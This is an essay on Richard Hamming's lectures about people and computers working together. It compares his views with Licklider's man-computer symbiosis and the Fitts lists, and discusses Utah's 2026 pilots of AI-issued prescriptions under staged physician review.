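# Richard Hamming on people and computers working together

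## What did Hamming say about people and computers working together?

Richard Hamming (1915–1998) was an American mathematician who ran large scientific calculations on some of the earliest computers. He invented error-correcting codes, which let a machine find and fix a wrong digit in its own data. Late in life he taught military officers a course on how to think about technology, and he devoted three of its lectures to artificial intelligence. In them he left open whether machines can think. He was more interested in how much a person and a machine could do together.

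Hamming came to computing through the atomic bomb project. Loomis and Potter (2002), in *Richard W. Hamming*, write that he was invited to Los Alamos in April 1945 to keep the IBM relay computers running so that the physicists could return to their own work. In 1946 he moved to Bell Telephone Laboratories, where he stayed for thirty years. His frustration with a failed computation there led to his error-correcting codes. According to the University of St Andrews' *Richard Wesley Hamming*, he left a problem running over a weekend in 1947 and found on Monday that an early error had left him with no results to give his colleagues. He reasoned that if a machine could detect that an error had occurred, it should also be able to detect where, and since every digit was a 0 or a 1, locating the wrong one was enough to correct it. In a string of fifty digits, six check digits are enough to do this.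 The Association for Computing Machinery gave him its Turing Award in 1968 for the codes and for his work on numerical methods and automatic coding.

Hamming's most famous sentence, the motto of his 1962 textbook, was "The purpose of computation is insight, not numbers." Insight is something a person has, so the motto assumes that someone will learn from the results. The mathematician Philip J. Davis, who knew Hamming slightly, had the impression that he was evasive when people asked what he meant by it. Davis (1998), in *Richard Hamming*, called him a "technological realist" who, roughly, saw no need to ask why a piece of mathematics worked if it worked in the real world.

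In 1976 Hamming joined the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. Students there nicknamed his course "Hamming on Hamming" because so much of it came out of his own career. He gave its three lectures on artificial intelligence on 7, 11 and 13 April 1995, according to the school's *Hamming on Hamming* page. In the book of the course, *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, Hamming (1997) described his classes as almost entirely military, about 15% of them foreign officers, and picked 2020 as the year to prepare them for. His students would one day decide what their organisations did with computers, which helps explain why he took up "Can machines think?" as a matter of leadership in chapters 6 to 8, on artificial intelligence.

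### The question he wanted to replace

Chapter 6 starts with the poor record of the General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. About five general rules, plus the details of a particular field, were supposed to be enough to solve problems in that field, but they weren't. Hamming saw the proposed number of rules rise to 50, then 500, then 5,000, and had heard of 50,000. He thought enthusiasts were dangerous because a leader who takes it for granted that computers think is "very apt to fall into a first class failure". But a leader who is sure that they cannot think will be slow to use them. His students therefore could not safely take either belief for granted, and had to work out for themselves to what extent machines can think. The argument is about how each belief affects the person who holds it, so it applies whichever belief is true.

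Hamming had tried to settle whether machines can think by defining thinking, and failed. At Bell Labs in the late 1940s, a Jesuit-trained engineer proposed that thinking is whatever humans can do and machines cannot. Hamming and his colleagues answered that better machines and programs might shrink any such difference, perhaps to nothing. Under Alan Turing's test, a machine thinks if an average person at a teletype cannot tell it from a human. This seemed to Hamming to start with a hard case, when science normally starts with easy ones, so he looked for the smallest program that he would believe could think. He thought about this every night for a year without finding an answer, then decided that he had asked the wrong question and that thinking might be a matter of degree.

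On artificial intelligence, Hamming preferred to ask "Of all of life's burdens, which are those machines can relieve", or at least ease, rather than which human tasks machines can also do. His question judges machines by what people need, whereas the other invites a contest between machine and person. It can also be answered without defining thinking. It does not yet make a case for working together, though, because a machine might relieve a burden entirely by itself, and the person could be a partner or just a beneficiary.

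### Two programs and a paradox

Hamming next turned to what programs had done, relying mainly on two examples. The first is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, written at IBM. It chose moves with a formula that weighted features of the position such as control of the centre, kings and mobility. As Hamming told it, Samuel copied the program, changed one or more weights in the copy, and let the two versions play perhaps ten games. He kept the winner and repeated the process until changing those weights brought no further gain, then moved on to others. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* describes another mechanism, in which the program stored each position it met, along with whether the game ended in a win or a loss, and used those records in later decisions.

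Hamming added that the program ended up far better than Samuel and beat a Connecticut state champion. The opponent was not yet a champion, though the mistake probably didn't start with Hamming. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, IBM's Research News described Robert Nealey, the opponent in the 1962 game, as a former Connecticut champion, but Nealey didn't win that title until 1966 and seems to have earned his reputation by beating local players. The win was less impressive than Hamming believed, but his point about learning still holds because it depends on the program improving through play, not on whom it beat. He also addressed the objection that a programmer had told the machine how to learn, replying that a geometry teacher does much the same to a student, only less efficiently.

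The second case was a geometry proof that Hamming credited to a computer program. The theorem is that if two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles opposite them are equal too. Most pupils prove it by drawing a line down from the top and showing that the two halves match. The program's proof needs no extra line. It works by comparing a triangle ABC, in which AB equals AC, with the same triangle read as ACB. Side AB of the first corresponds to AC of the second, AC corresponds to AB, and the angle at A corresponds to itself. Two sides and the angle between them are equal, so the triangle is congruent to its mirror image, and the angle at B equals the angle at C. Hamming called this proof elegant, correct and surprising. He said that the people who wrote the program had not known it, and that one was inclined to credit the program with originality.

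The proof goes back to Pappus of Alexandria, around 320 AD, as ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) notes, and Hamming himself had seen it in a footnote to his Euclid. It also seems that no computer found it. ThatsMaths reports that Michael Deakin, a mathematician at Monash University, looked into the story and found a 1981 *New Yorker* interview with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In it, Minsky said he had produced the proof himself, "by hand simulation of what a machine might do". His notes in *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky* likewise credit the proof to "my 1956 hand-simulated geometry machine". Many people besides Hamming told the story. *From Pappus to today* (Deakin, 1990) opens with a version in which a computer finds the proof and the writer wonders why millions of schoolchildren never did. Herbert Gelernter described a real geometry program in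 1959, and people could easily have confused it with Minsky's hand simulation.

So the example fails as a case of a running program surprising the people who wrote it, but Hamming's explanation of where the proof came from still holds. He said the instructions were to try first to prove the theorem as it stood and to draw auxiliary lines only when stuck. A person or machine that follows that order will probably find Pappus's proof before the schoolbook one. In 1956 a person got an unexpected result by working through a machine's procedure, which is arguably closer to what Hamming cared about than the story he told.

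Hamming drew a paradox from the two cases. Before anyone writes the program, people agree that the task takes learning or originality. Once someone has written it, they see that it follows a routine and no longer call it learning or originality. He pointed out that, by this standard, a machine could never show that it was more than a machine. He asked his students whether this was fair, and how sure they were that they themselves were more than molecules bumping into molecules.

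The paradox does show people changing their standard for thinking, but they can have a good reason to stop applying the word to a machine. Hamming supplied one himself a few pages later, when he suggested that thinking may lie in how something is done rather than in what is done. A child multiplying two three-digit numbers seemed to him to be thinking. When he did the same multiplication, it felt more like a conditioned response, and when a computer did it, he had no sense of thinking at all. If the manner matters, then someone who changes their mind after reading a program's code has learned something relevant. Hamming never reconciled the two ideas. In chapter 8, he included the suggestion about manner in a list of points for students to argue over.

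That list also included a distinction between logical novelty, meaning a result not already contained in what one started from, and psychological novelty, meaning a result that is merely surprising. He said that machines in working order produce only psychological novelty, and he doubted that people produce logical novelty. In his view, all of mathematics is only psychologically new once the postulates, definitions and logic are set. By this reasoning, originality gives people no clear advantage over machines.

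### The combination and the ego

The first of Hamming's two central statements comes in chapter 7, after a passage on composers who use computers. He wrote that the kind of artificial intelligence that interested him was "what can the human and machine do together", not the competition between them. He stated this as an interest and offered no argument for it. He immediately added that robots would displace many people from routine work, and he doubted that many coal miners, for example, would make useful programmers.

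In chapter 8 Hamming goes beyond interest and claims that it is "the combination of man-machine which is important". He calls the conflict between the two only "supposed", a product of people's "all too human egos". The idea of a close partnership was not new (J. C. R. Licklider had published his proposal for "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960), but Hamming added an explanation of why people see a conflict. The teaching slides cited as Hamming (2003), *Artificial Intelligence III*, are easy to mistake for his own work, but they are dated 20 April 2003, five years after his death. They paraphrase his line as "the combination of human and computer" and leave out the egos. They also add a warning against wishful thinking by people who hope that machines cannot think, which balances the book's warning to people who hope that they can. The slides are evidence of how the school continued to teach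 his course, not of his wording.

In his lecture of 7 April, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Hamming (1995) told the class that the underlying problem with "can machines think?" is "your personal ego". He said that you know machines calculate faster, more cheaply and more reliably than you do, and you don't like feeling inferior to something you built. In the book, he wrote that people want to believe machines can think, because such machines could help them so much, but also want not to believe it, because they want to go on feeling important.

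His evidence came from classroom discussions, which were hostile to machines year after year, though a little less so each time. When students said they would not want their lives to depend on a machine, he asked whether they were against pacemakers. When they said they did not want machines to control their lives, he brought up traffic lights. He was exasperated that they clung to a supposed superiority instead of looking for places where a machine would improve matters. He answered that claim of superiority with a list, which first appears at the end of chapter 1 and returns in both later chapters.

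| Advantage of computers over people | Hamming's gloss, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Economics | Much cheaper, and the gap is growing |
| Speed | Much faster |
| Accuracy | Much more precise |
| Reliability | Far ahead; many machines correct their own errors |
| Rapidity of control | Many aircraft are unstable and need a fast computer to fly |
| Freedom from boredom | Overwhelming |
| Bandwidth in and out | Overwhelming again |
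| Ease of retraining | One changes the program; a person has to unlearn first |
| Hostile environments | Space, deep water, radiation, war, unhealthy factories |
| Personnel problems | No pensions, squabbles, unions, leave or egos |

Hamming listed the advantages of machines but not those of humans, telling his students that almost all of them had already started listing the latter in their heads. The tease is fair enough, but it leaves a gap in his argument. Every entry in his table is a reason to prefer the machine, and the last is a reason to avoid having staff. A case for combining people and machines needs at least one thing that people do better, and a way of combining the two that preserves it. Chapter 8 concedes that people are superior in some areas, adding that these are "seldom where you first think they are", but does not identify them.

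The ego argument plausibly explains why officers, doctors and other experts resist a machine that would help them, but it does not show that an expert plus a machine does better than the machine alone. A manager with no vanity could read the ten advantages of machines and conclude that they should replace the people. An objection with a bad motive can also be correct, and a doctor who resents a diagnostic program may be right about its mistakes. Vanity can also lead people to favor working with machines, since it is flattering to believe that people will always be needed in the loop.

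Hamming called the conflict between people and machines a supposed one, a matter of pride, but in the previous chapter he had said that lower-level jobs were disappearing and that there was no real evidence for the hope of training most people for higher-level ones. If programs did a much better job than current doctors, he asked, where would that leave the doctors? That question concerns their livelihoods as well as their pride. He told his students to ask of any opinion what evidence would persuade them to give it up. He named no such evidence for his own claim about combining people and machines, and chapters 6 to 8 contain no trial that compares a person alone, a machine alone and the two together.

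Hamming left open what machines might eventually do, so the claim should not be read as a polite way of saying that they have limits. He never said that they cannot think. He did say that the leaders of the field had made extravagant predictions, most of which would not come true within his students' lifetimes, "though many will in the fullness of time". At the end of chapter 7, where he had meant to estimate the limits of what computers could be used for, he wrote that he could do very little because nobody had defined the words. He also challenged anyone who thought that a machine could not do some clearly specified thing to say how sure they were that it would never do it better than a person.

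Hamming suspected that some of what people know cannot be put into words, and so cannot be put into instructions. The troubles of rule-based programs had strengthened this suspicion, which was the closest he came to drawing a boundary between what people and computers can do. He observed that experts seem to rely on patterns built up over about ten years of work, and can report only the conscious part of what they do. He did not conclude from this that there were things machines would never manage. He added only a bracketed remark to his challenge about clearly specified tasks, saying that perhaps "clearly specified" just means that you can write a program.

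## Which work did he give to the machine, and which to the person?

Hamming had no general theory of function allocation, which means deciding which parts of a job go to a person and which to a machine. His bracketed remark suggests a simple rule, that the machine does whatever someone can write a program for and the person does the rest, but he never adopted it. The closest he came to a theory was to write in chapter 7 that machines do routine jobs best and so free people for "more humane jobs". His examples are more useful. They fall into roughly four arrangements, though he did not group them this way and a few would fit in two.

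| Arrangement | Hamming's examples | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| The machine handles fast detail | Unstable aircraft | Decides on the strategy |
| The person guides the machine stage by stage | Algebra, chemical synthesis, music | Chooses what to do next |
| The machine watches or advises | Ward monitors, diagnosis | Treats the patient or signs the order |
| The machine acts alone | A vehicle on Mars | Sets the goal and writes the program beforehand |

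### Four arrangements

The fastest aircraft of Hamming's day were unstable, and a computer had to steady them millisecond by millisecond. No pilot could do that, so the computer took no work away from pilots, and Hamming left them "the strategy in the large". He described the same technique in the laboratory, where a fast computer can hold an experiment right at the edge of stability and so measure something very accurately. He did not dwell on the risk that a pilot who cannot fly the aircraft unaided cannot take over if the computer fails.

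Hamming found it curious that algebra programs needed a person to direct them when a program could prove geometry theorems unaided. He partly blamed the instruction to "simplify", which has no fixed meaning because the best form of an expression depends on what comes next. For example, 1/(x² − 1) is compact and easy to evaluate, but ½[1/(x − 1) − 1/(x + 1)] is easier to integrate because each piece has a simple integral. A program can correctly convert either form into the other, but someone has to know which one the work calls for.

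In algebra, the person contributes knowledge of what a simplification is for, and this contribution shrinks whenever a programmer manages to write that purpose down. James Slagle's 1961 MIT thesis described an integration program that, by Hamming's account, could compete with the average MIT engineering undergraduate in both range and cost. Nobody had to specify what "simplify" meant, because Slagle had already settled what the simplifying was for.

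A program for planning how to synthesize chemical compounds worked in much the same way. It gave the chemist possible routes with their costs, reaction times and yields, and the chemist could explore them or return to an old compound when the price of materials changed. In music, Max Mathews and John Pierce of Bell Labs had a computer calculate the height of the sound wave at each instant, so a composer could produce any sound that a recording can hold. They also had the computer compose, following the rules of composition and choosing at random where the rules left a choice. Hamming therefore did not reserve even composing for people, but he left them to judge "what sounds are worth producing, not what can be done". He thought composers would also develop a style faster, since they could hear a piece at once instead of waiting years for a performance.

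On a hospital ward, the computer monitors patients and a nurse treats them. Hamming doubted that full-time nurses without computers could equal "the combination of computer and nurse". This is the closest his three chapters come to comparing a team with one of its members, though he gave no measurements. It is also an easy case for the combination, because a monitor cannot give an injection and so could not do better without the nurse.

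Sometimes no person can respond in time. Hamming expected vehicles to explore Mars, where a signal and its answer could take 20 minutes or more. Suppose, for illustration, that a rover moves at 4 centimetres a second. If it asks Earth for advice and keeps going, it travels 48 metres in the 20 minutes before the answer arrives. If it stopped to ask permission after every metre, it would drive for 25 seconds and wait for 20 minutes each time, and would need more than 16 hours to cover the same distance. Stopping also helps little if the ground is already giving way under the front wheels. People on Earth therefore have to contribute earlier, by choosing the goal and writing the program.

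This arrangement is hard to reconcile with a warning in the next chapter. Hamming wrote that simple robots are fairly effective where there can be no surprises, but that elsewhere a routine response "can spell disaster". An unexplored planet is full of surprises, so the machine has to work alone in the conditions he thought suited it least. He seems to have recognized this, because he used the Mars vehicle as his example of why people need artificial intelligence.

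### The equivalent job

Hamming thought that tasks would change once the machine arrived, so dividing up a list of existing tasks can mislead. His rule, repeated in chapters 2, 5 and 7, was that a machine should do an equivalent job, reaching the same end in a redesigned way rather than copying the old steps. Businesses that moved from hand accounting to machines had to alter their accounting systems. Manufacturers who moved from hand to machine fabrication switched from mainly screws and bolts to rivets and welding. For a warship he suggested robots that run on rails from the ceiling, because things fall to the deck in a storm or a battle and a robot cannot step over them as easily as a sailor can. He advised designers to begin with the essentials of the job and to plan for field maintenance from the start, because maintenance often costs more than anything else in the long run.

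His best evidence came from the Brookhaven cyclotron, a particle accelerator that Bell Labs used heavily. Jack Kane, a scientist, had what Hamming called the wild idea, for that time, of attaching a small computer to it, a Scientific Data Systems (SDS) 910. The computer gathered and reduced the data during a run and displayed it on a small oscilloscope. If researchers saw that a specimen was slightly out of the beam, or that something odd was happening near the edge of the spectrum, they could stop and change the experiment instead of discovering the trouble after the run had ended. Hamming believed that this cheap computer at least doubled the effective productivity of the huge, expensive accelerator.

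The SDS 910 did not make the cyclotron faster. If the whole gain had come from cutting bad runs short, at least half of the beam time must previously have been wasted. That seems high, and some of the gain probably came from better experiments, which are harder to count. Hamming gave no figures. He was also not neutral, because he had vouched for Kane and had gone to Los Angeles to find out from the manufacturer's president whether the company would survive. Still, he gave a plausible and specific explanation of the gain, which was that the computer did the arithmetic quickly enough for a person's judgement to matter during the run.

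The division of labour between researchers and machine then changed, and the original one would no longer have been right. Bell Labs began to put small computers into other laboratories, at first to collect and display data, and soon also to drive the experiments by generating the voltages that controlled them. Hamming remarked that they had got the machine in "under one pretext" and that its presence later changed both the problem and how they used the machine.

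He also had a case in which the managers got the redesign wrong, because they thought up-to-date data was essential to the job. Boeing planned to keep the current state of an aircraft design on one tape that every group would use. But an engineer who changes the shape of a wing and sees an improvement has to know that the wing caused it, and with a shared tape the cause might be a change that another group had just made. According to Hamming, who was at Boeing on what he called a two-week "snooping job" for its top management, each group copied the tape, worked without updates, and added its changes to the shared tape at the end.

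### The doctor at the end

Hamming said more about who should do what in medicine than in any other field. He argued that doctors are unreliable because they are human, and that a doctor may never have seen a case of a rare disease, whereas people can load a machine with all the relevant diseases and it will not forget them. The program would take the symptoms and either give a diagnosis or call for more tests. Hamming expected that machines would probably match or beat the average doctor in the long run. He used the average doctor for comparison because average doctors treat most people, while the very best can personally treat only a few.

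He added that the program could store probabilities and adjust them quickly in an epidemic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two diseases cause the same cough, and that 1 patient in 1,000 has the first and 9 in 1,000 have the second. A coughing patient then has a 10% chance of having the first. If an epidemic makes the first disease ten times as common, that chance rises to about 53%, and the first disease becomes the better guess for the same symptoms. A program can make that correction as soon as someone enters the new figures.

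Hamming himself suspected that experts cannot put everything they know into words, so a program built from doctors' rules would lack whatever the doctors could not explain. He also believed studies had shown that world-famous medical experts were not much better than beginners, which partly answers this objection. If so, the program loses little by missing the experts' intuition, but the experts are also a poor source of rules.

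Hamming thought the law would limit the machine's role in medicine. A doctor who shows "due prudence" and makes a mistake is forgiven, on the ground that to err is human. With a program, he asked, "whom do you sue?" It could be the programmer, the experts who supplied the rules, or the people who wrote the rules out in detail or put them in order. A lawyer could also examine the program and prove that it contained a mistake, which nobody can do with a doctor's thinking. That is true of programs made of explicit rules, but much less so of today's neural networks. So Hamming predicted a lot of computer-assisted diagnosis but, "for a long time", a human doctor between the patient and the machine. He expected people to get personal programs for diagnosing themselves, but doubted that they would have the authority to prescribe themselves the drugs they needed without "a human doctor to sign the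 order".

On Hamming's account, doctors stay involved in diagnosis because the courts know how to treat doctors. He did not argue that a doctor's judgement would improve on the machine's, so diagnosis is a weaker example of partnership than the cyclotron. His prediction also depends on the law, which a legislature can change even if the machine doesn't improve.

Utah has begun to do so. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state's January 2026 agreement with the company Doctronic set up the country's first state-approved program in which an AI system can legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The system may renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions, but may not start new ones, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. At first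 a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Later a doctor checks soon after the system has issued the prescription, and finally doctors review only a random sample. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, doctors verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the later sample is about 10%.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, signed a letter recommending that the program be suspended at once. State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they argued that the program was already safe because a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That addressed the request to suspend it in April but not the worry about later stages,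 since the pilot is meant to find out whether the program can rely less on physician review.

The case Hamming had doubted, a new prescription, came in October. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to prescribe for acne, starting at $4.99 a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterward, every day. After that, physicians review a sample once a week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. It covers only skin treatments for adults and excludes severe acne. The system works from facial images and structured clinical data, and can choose only among treatments that people have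 already approved. This is an equivalent job in Hamming's sense, because nobody has tried to reproduce the office visit.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. Agreement is a reasonable test of whether the program is fit to stand in for a doctor, but it cannot show that the program is better than one, as Hamming expected it would be, because every disagreement lowers the program's score even if the doctor was wrong. In the Doctronic pilot, reviewers also analyse each disagreement and assess its risk. Utah may not have the authority to permit all this. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, said that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the Nolla system is a medical device that needs federal review.

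Utah has also started to answer the question of whom to sue. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) notes that Doctronic and firms like it need malpractice insurance that expressly covers the AI's decisions about patients. A draft law of 24 November 2026 would go further, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). For systems that act before a clinician reviews the result, anyone who controls the system, including the developer, would count as a health care provider. A patient could sue them for malpractice and recover the full amount from any one of them. That liability would cover much of Hamming's list of possible defendants, which had looked like an obstacle.

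The same draft sets a strict standard for a doctor's review. A licensed provider must evaluate each output for the specific patient before that patient receives it, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, and review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time do not count. By this standard, the later stages of both pilots have no meaningful review, and such systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. The draft has no bill number yet, and the legislature would take it up in 2027.

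Hamming assumed that the law would go on forgiving a prudent doctor, but a machine's advice can change what people regard as prudent. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic summarises, Bernstein and colleagues had 652 adults read a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the plaintiff. That rose to 72.9% when an AI had caught the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when readers also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The participants were reading a written case, not serving on a real jury, but the differences are large. The doctor who has the final say may take on more legal risk by overruling the machine than by working without it.

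### Whom the partnership leaves out

Nearly all the people who work with machines in Hamming's examples are skilled: pilots, chemists, composers, researchers, nurses and doctors. Other people appear only when a machine replaces them. For instance, he mentioned that machines had taken over much of the analysis of blood samples from "unreliable humans looking through microscopes", and he described no new role for them.

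Hamming doubted that coal miners could be turned into programmers, but his doubt depended on the meaning of programming. He allowed that most people can program if that includes getting money from a bank machine or dialling a telephone, since both feed instructions to an elaborate program. He defined programming in the classical sense as analysing a situation carefully and then specifying in detail what to do. He did not know what fraction of people could compete with computers at that, even with helpful menus on the screen. He offered no data on retraining, so his doubt was an impression from a long career among programmers. But he was right to ask for evidence from those who assumed that training would solve the problem.

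Hamming called it "hopeless to try to answer" whether computers create more jobs than they remove. Even a net gain would not have settled his worry about lower-level workers, since the new jobs might go to different people. Hamming knew that over 90% of Americans were essentially farmers around 1780, and he guessed that by 2020 fewer than a quarter of civilian workers would be handling physical things. The farmers' descendants found other work, but the change took two centuries, and a miner who loses a job at fifty has perhaps fifteen working years left.

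Nolla's hope for its acne program is close to Hamming's idea of more humane jobs. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that if the app takes the routine cases, dermatologists can concentrate on more complex ones, including patients at risk of skin cancer. That could well happen, because dermatologists are already trained for the harder work. Utah's draft law would also give clinicians some protection. According to Nonalgorithmic, hospitals could not make using an AI tool a condition of employment. A clinician could then refuse to work with the machine and keep the job, but the rule would not help someone whose whole job the machine had taken over.

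## How does his view differ from Licklider's man-computer symbiosis?

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed coupling a person and a computer so closely that they would think through a problem together. His case was fuller than the one Hamming made in his book 37 years later. Licklider described what the person and the computer would each do, what equipment was missing and how long the arrangement might last. Hamming left most of this open.

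### Licklider's proposal

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology and explained it with the fig tree. The tree cannot reproduce without the one kind of insect that pollinates it, and the insect's larva lives in the tree's ovary and depends on it for food. The comparison is loose, because a person can still think without a computer. Licklider said that no man-computer symbiosis existed yet.

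Licklider contrasted symbiosis with J. D. North's "mechanically extended man", in which the person supplies all the initiative and direction and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. He also contrasted it with "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short. Their operators mainly did the tasks that had proved infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". Hamming's doctor who signs the order for a diagnostic program is in much the same position, but is there because the law requires it.

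Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve them. Programs at the time had to provide for every alternative in advance and stopped when an unforeseen one arose, so they were little use to someone who did not yet know what to ask. He also wanted computers to respond fast enough for people to use them while thinking. To show how far off that was, he imagined a commander directing a battle by computer. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer, then prints 20 feet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to test in simulation. Nearly all the delay came before the calculation, so a faster computer would hardly have helped.

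Licklider's evidence that people needed help from computers came from studying himself. He could find no time-and-motion study of technical thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did in the hours he regarded as work. Keeping records soon became his main activity, so he recorded less detail than he had planned. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise, but no two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours making the figures comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on by whether the clerical work was feasible.

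If the 85% figure is right, Licklider spent only about nine minutes of each working hour thinking. A machine that did all the preparation instantly would have let him do up to 6.7 times as much thinking in the same hours, and halving the preparation time would have let him do about 1.7 times as much. These estimates may be too high, because someone who plots a graph by hand can have ideas while doing it. He also spent some of the 85% telling an assistant how to plot, and a computer needs instructions too.

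Licklider logged only his own time, so his log can't establish how other people spend theirs. He hoped that he was not typical, but feared that he was. He also did not repeat the work with a computer, so he did not measure any gain from using one. His speech example is still enough to show that hours of clerical work can hold up a scientist who needs only seconds to reach a conclusion.

In the partnership Licklider foresaw, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also contribute partial memories, such as that someone did relevant work around 1947 and roughly where it was published. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. Licklider predicted that the partnership would be much more effective than a person alone. He did not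 compare it with a machine alone, which in 1960 could rival people only in restricted areas.

### Where the two men differ

Licklider wanted a person and a computer to work like two engineers at a desk, sketching graphs and writing equations to each other on the same surface. Most of Hamming's examples involve looser cooperation. The Brookhaven cyclotron comes closest to Licklider's idea, because researchers there could change an experiment during a run. The Mars vehicle would not count as symbiosis, because people finish their part before the difficulty arises. Cost also shaped what each man pictured. Licklider thought a large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person to use alone, so many users would have to share it. By the time of the cyclotron work, a small computer was cheap enough to use for a single experiment.

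Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. He wrote that people give one another goals but have to give a computer the exact steps. Hamming's trouble with "simplify" in algebra is an example, because the word names a goal without giving any steps.

Both men left the goals to people. Licklider added "at least in the early years" and did not say what would happen later. Hamming thought choosing goals became more important as machines improved. He wrote that engineers had once been limited mainly by what they could do, but could now design almost anything and had to ask what they wanted to do. He was writing about engineering design, though, and did not repeat the point in his chapters on artificial intelligence.

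Licklider and Hamming pictured different people in charge of the machine. Licklider guessed that a corporation president would take up a computer only as a hobby, because business moves slowly enough for briefings, and specialists could run the machine for him. He thought a military commander needed one more, since a commander might have only ten minutes to make a critical decision. Hamming addressed future leaders in any field.

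Hamming's rule of the equivalent job has only a partial counterpart in Licklider's paper. Licklider mainly wanted to redesign the computer, including its memory, language and displays. He planned to hand over clerical work he already did, such as plotting graphs, and did not ask whether a redesigned job would still need them. But he did expect some new ways of working. For example, a computer could turn a static equation into a moving model, and a person could watch how it behaved.

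They seem to disagree outright about rare events. Licklider assigned very improbable situations to people, and argued that the small probabilities often add up to far too much to neglect. For example, if a system can fail in 1,000 independent ways, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance on a given day, the chance of at least one failure that day is about 9.5%. Hamming, by contrast, counted rare diseases as a reason to use a machine. Both can be right, because a rare disease is in the textbooks and someone can load it into a program, whereas Licklider was also thinking of situations for which the computer has no routine.

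Hamming agreed that a routine response to a situation like that could end in disaster, but he did not want a person standing by. He wrote that "you cannot have a human backup", often because people get bored, and quoted a description of flying as "hours of boredom and seconds of sheer panic". Ten psychologists had raised the same worry in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). They wrote that a controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having followed the traffic for at least a short time beforehand. They also thought that monitoring was one of the worst jobs for keeping a person alert, and suggested that machines should generally monitor people instead. They wanted researchers to test this in real workplaces. If they were right, Licklider's arrangement has an advantage over a human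 backup, because someone who has been working on the problem all along already knows the situation.

Licklider expected the partnership to end, though he hardly forecast when. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis, which left 15 to use it, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He conceded the distant future to machines partly to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", so he counted himself as one. He also hoped that the General Problem Solver would free programs from their narrow fields. By the 1990s Hamming knew that this hope had failed, yet he set no limit on what machines might do and gave no end date for the partnership.

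Licklider's position is easier to defend because he treated symbiosis as an interim stage. If machines alone come to think better than people and machines together, he can say that this stage is over. Hamming said that the combination is what matters, so he would have to explain why it still mattered in that case, and he never did.

### Influence, and Engelbart's programme

The resemblance does not show that Hamming took the idea from Licklider. Hamming does not mention Licklider in his three chapters on artificial intelligence, and Licklider is not in the book's index. The index is weak evidence, since it also leaves out Newell and Simon, whom Hamming discusses in chapter 6. Hamming could easily have known Licklider's paper, which cites speech research at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where Hamming was working when it appeared. But he could equally have reached the idea through his own work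 with computers in laboratories.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, credited Licklider in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) with coining the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" and making the clearest general case for using the modern computer in this way. Engelbart wanted to increase a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find a solution. He treated the person as part of a system that also included artifacts, language, methods and training, and he expected an improvement in one part to lead to improvements in the others.

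Engelbart imagined an architect designing a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect chooses and adjusts the form, while the clerk shows any view on request and calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. This is close to Licklider's division of labour, but Engelbart put more weight on new methods of working, which is closer to Hamming's idea of an equivalent job. Engelbart was more hopeful than Hamming about training. He thought native intelligence was unlikely to be what limited a person's effectiveness, whereas Hamming doubted that most people could be trained for higher-level work. Neither offered data, and Engelbart presented his report as a framework for research and described the architect as fiction.

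### Fitts's lists and Jordan's objection

The 1951 report on air traffic control by Fitts and colleagues is best known for two lists, one of what people do better and one of what machines do better. The first includes detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Hamming's ten advantages of computers look much like the second list, though they are not identical to it.

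| Machines are better at, in Fitts and colleagues | Nearest items in Hamming's list |
|---|---|
| Responding quickly, and applying force smoothly and precisely | Speed, accuracy, rapidity of control |
| Repetitive, routine tasks | Reliability, freedom from boredom |
| Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | Ease of retraining |
| Deductive reasoning, including computation | Speed, accuracy |
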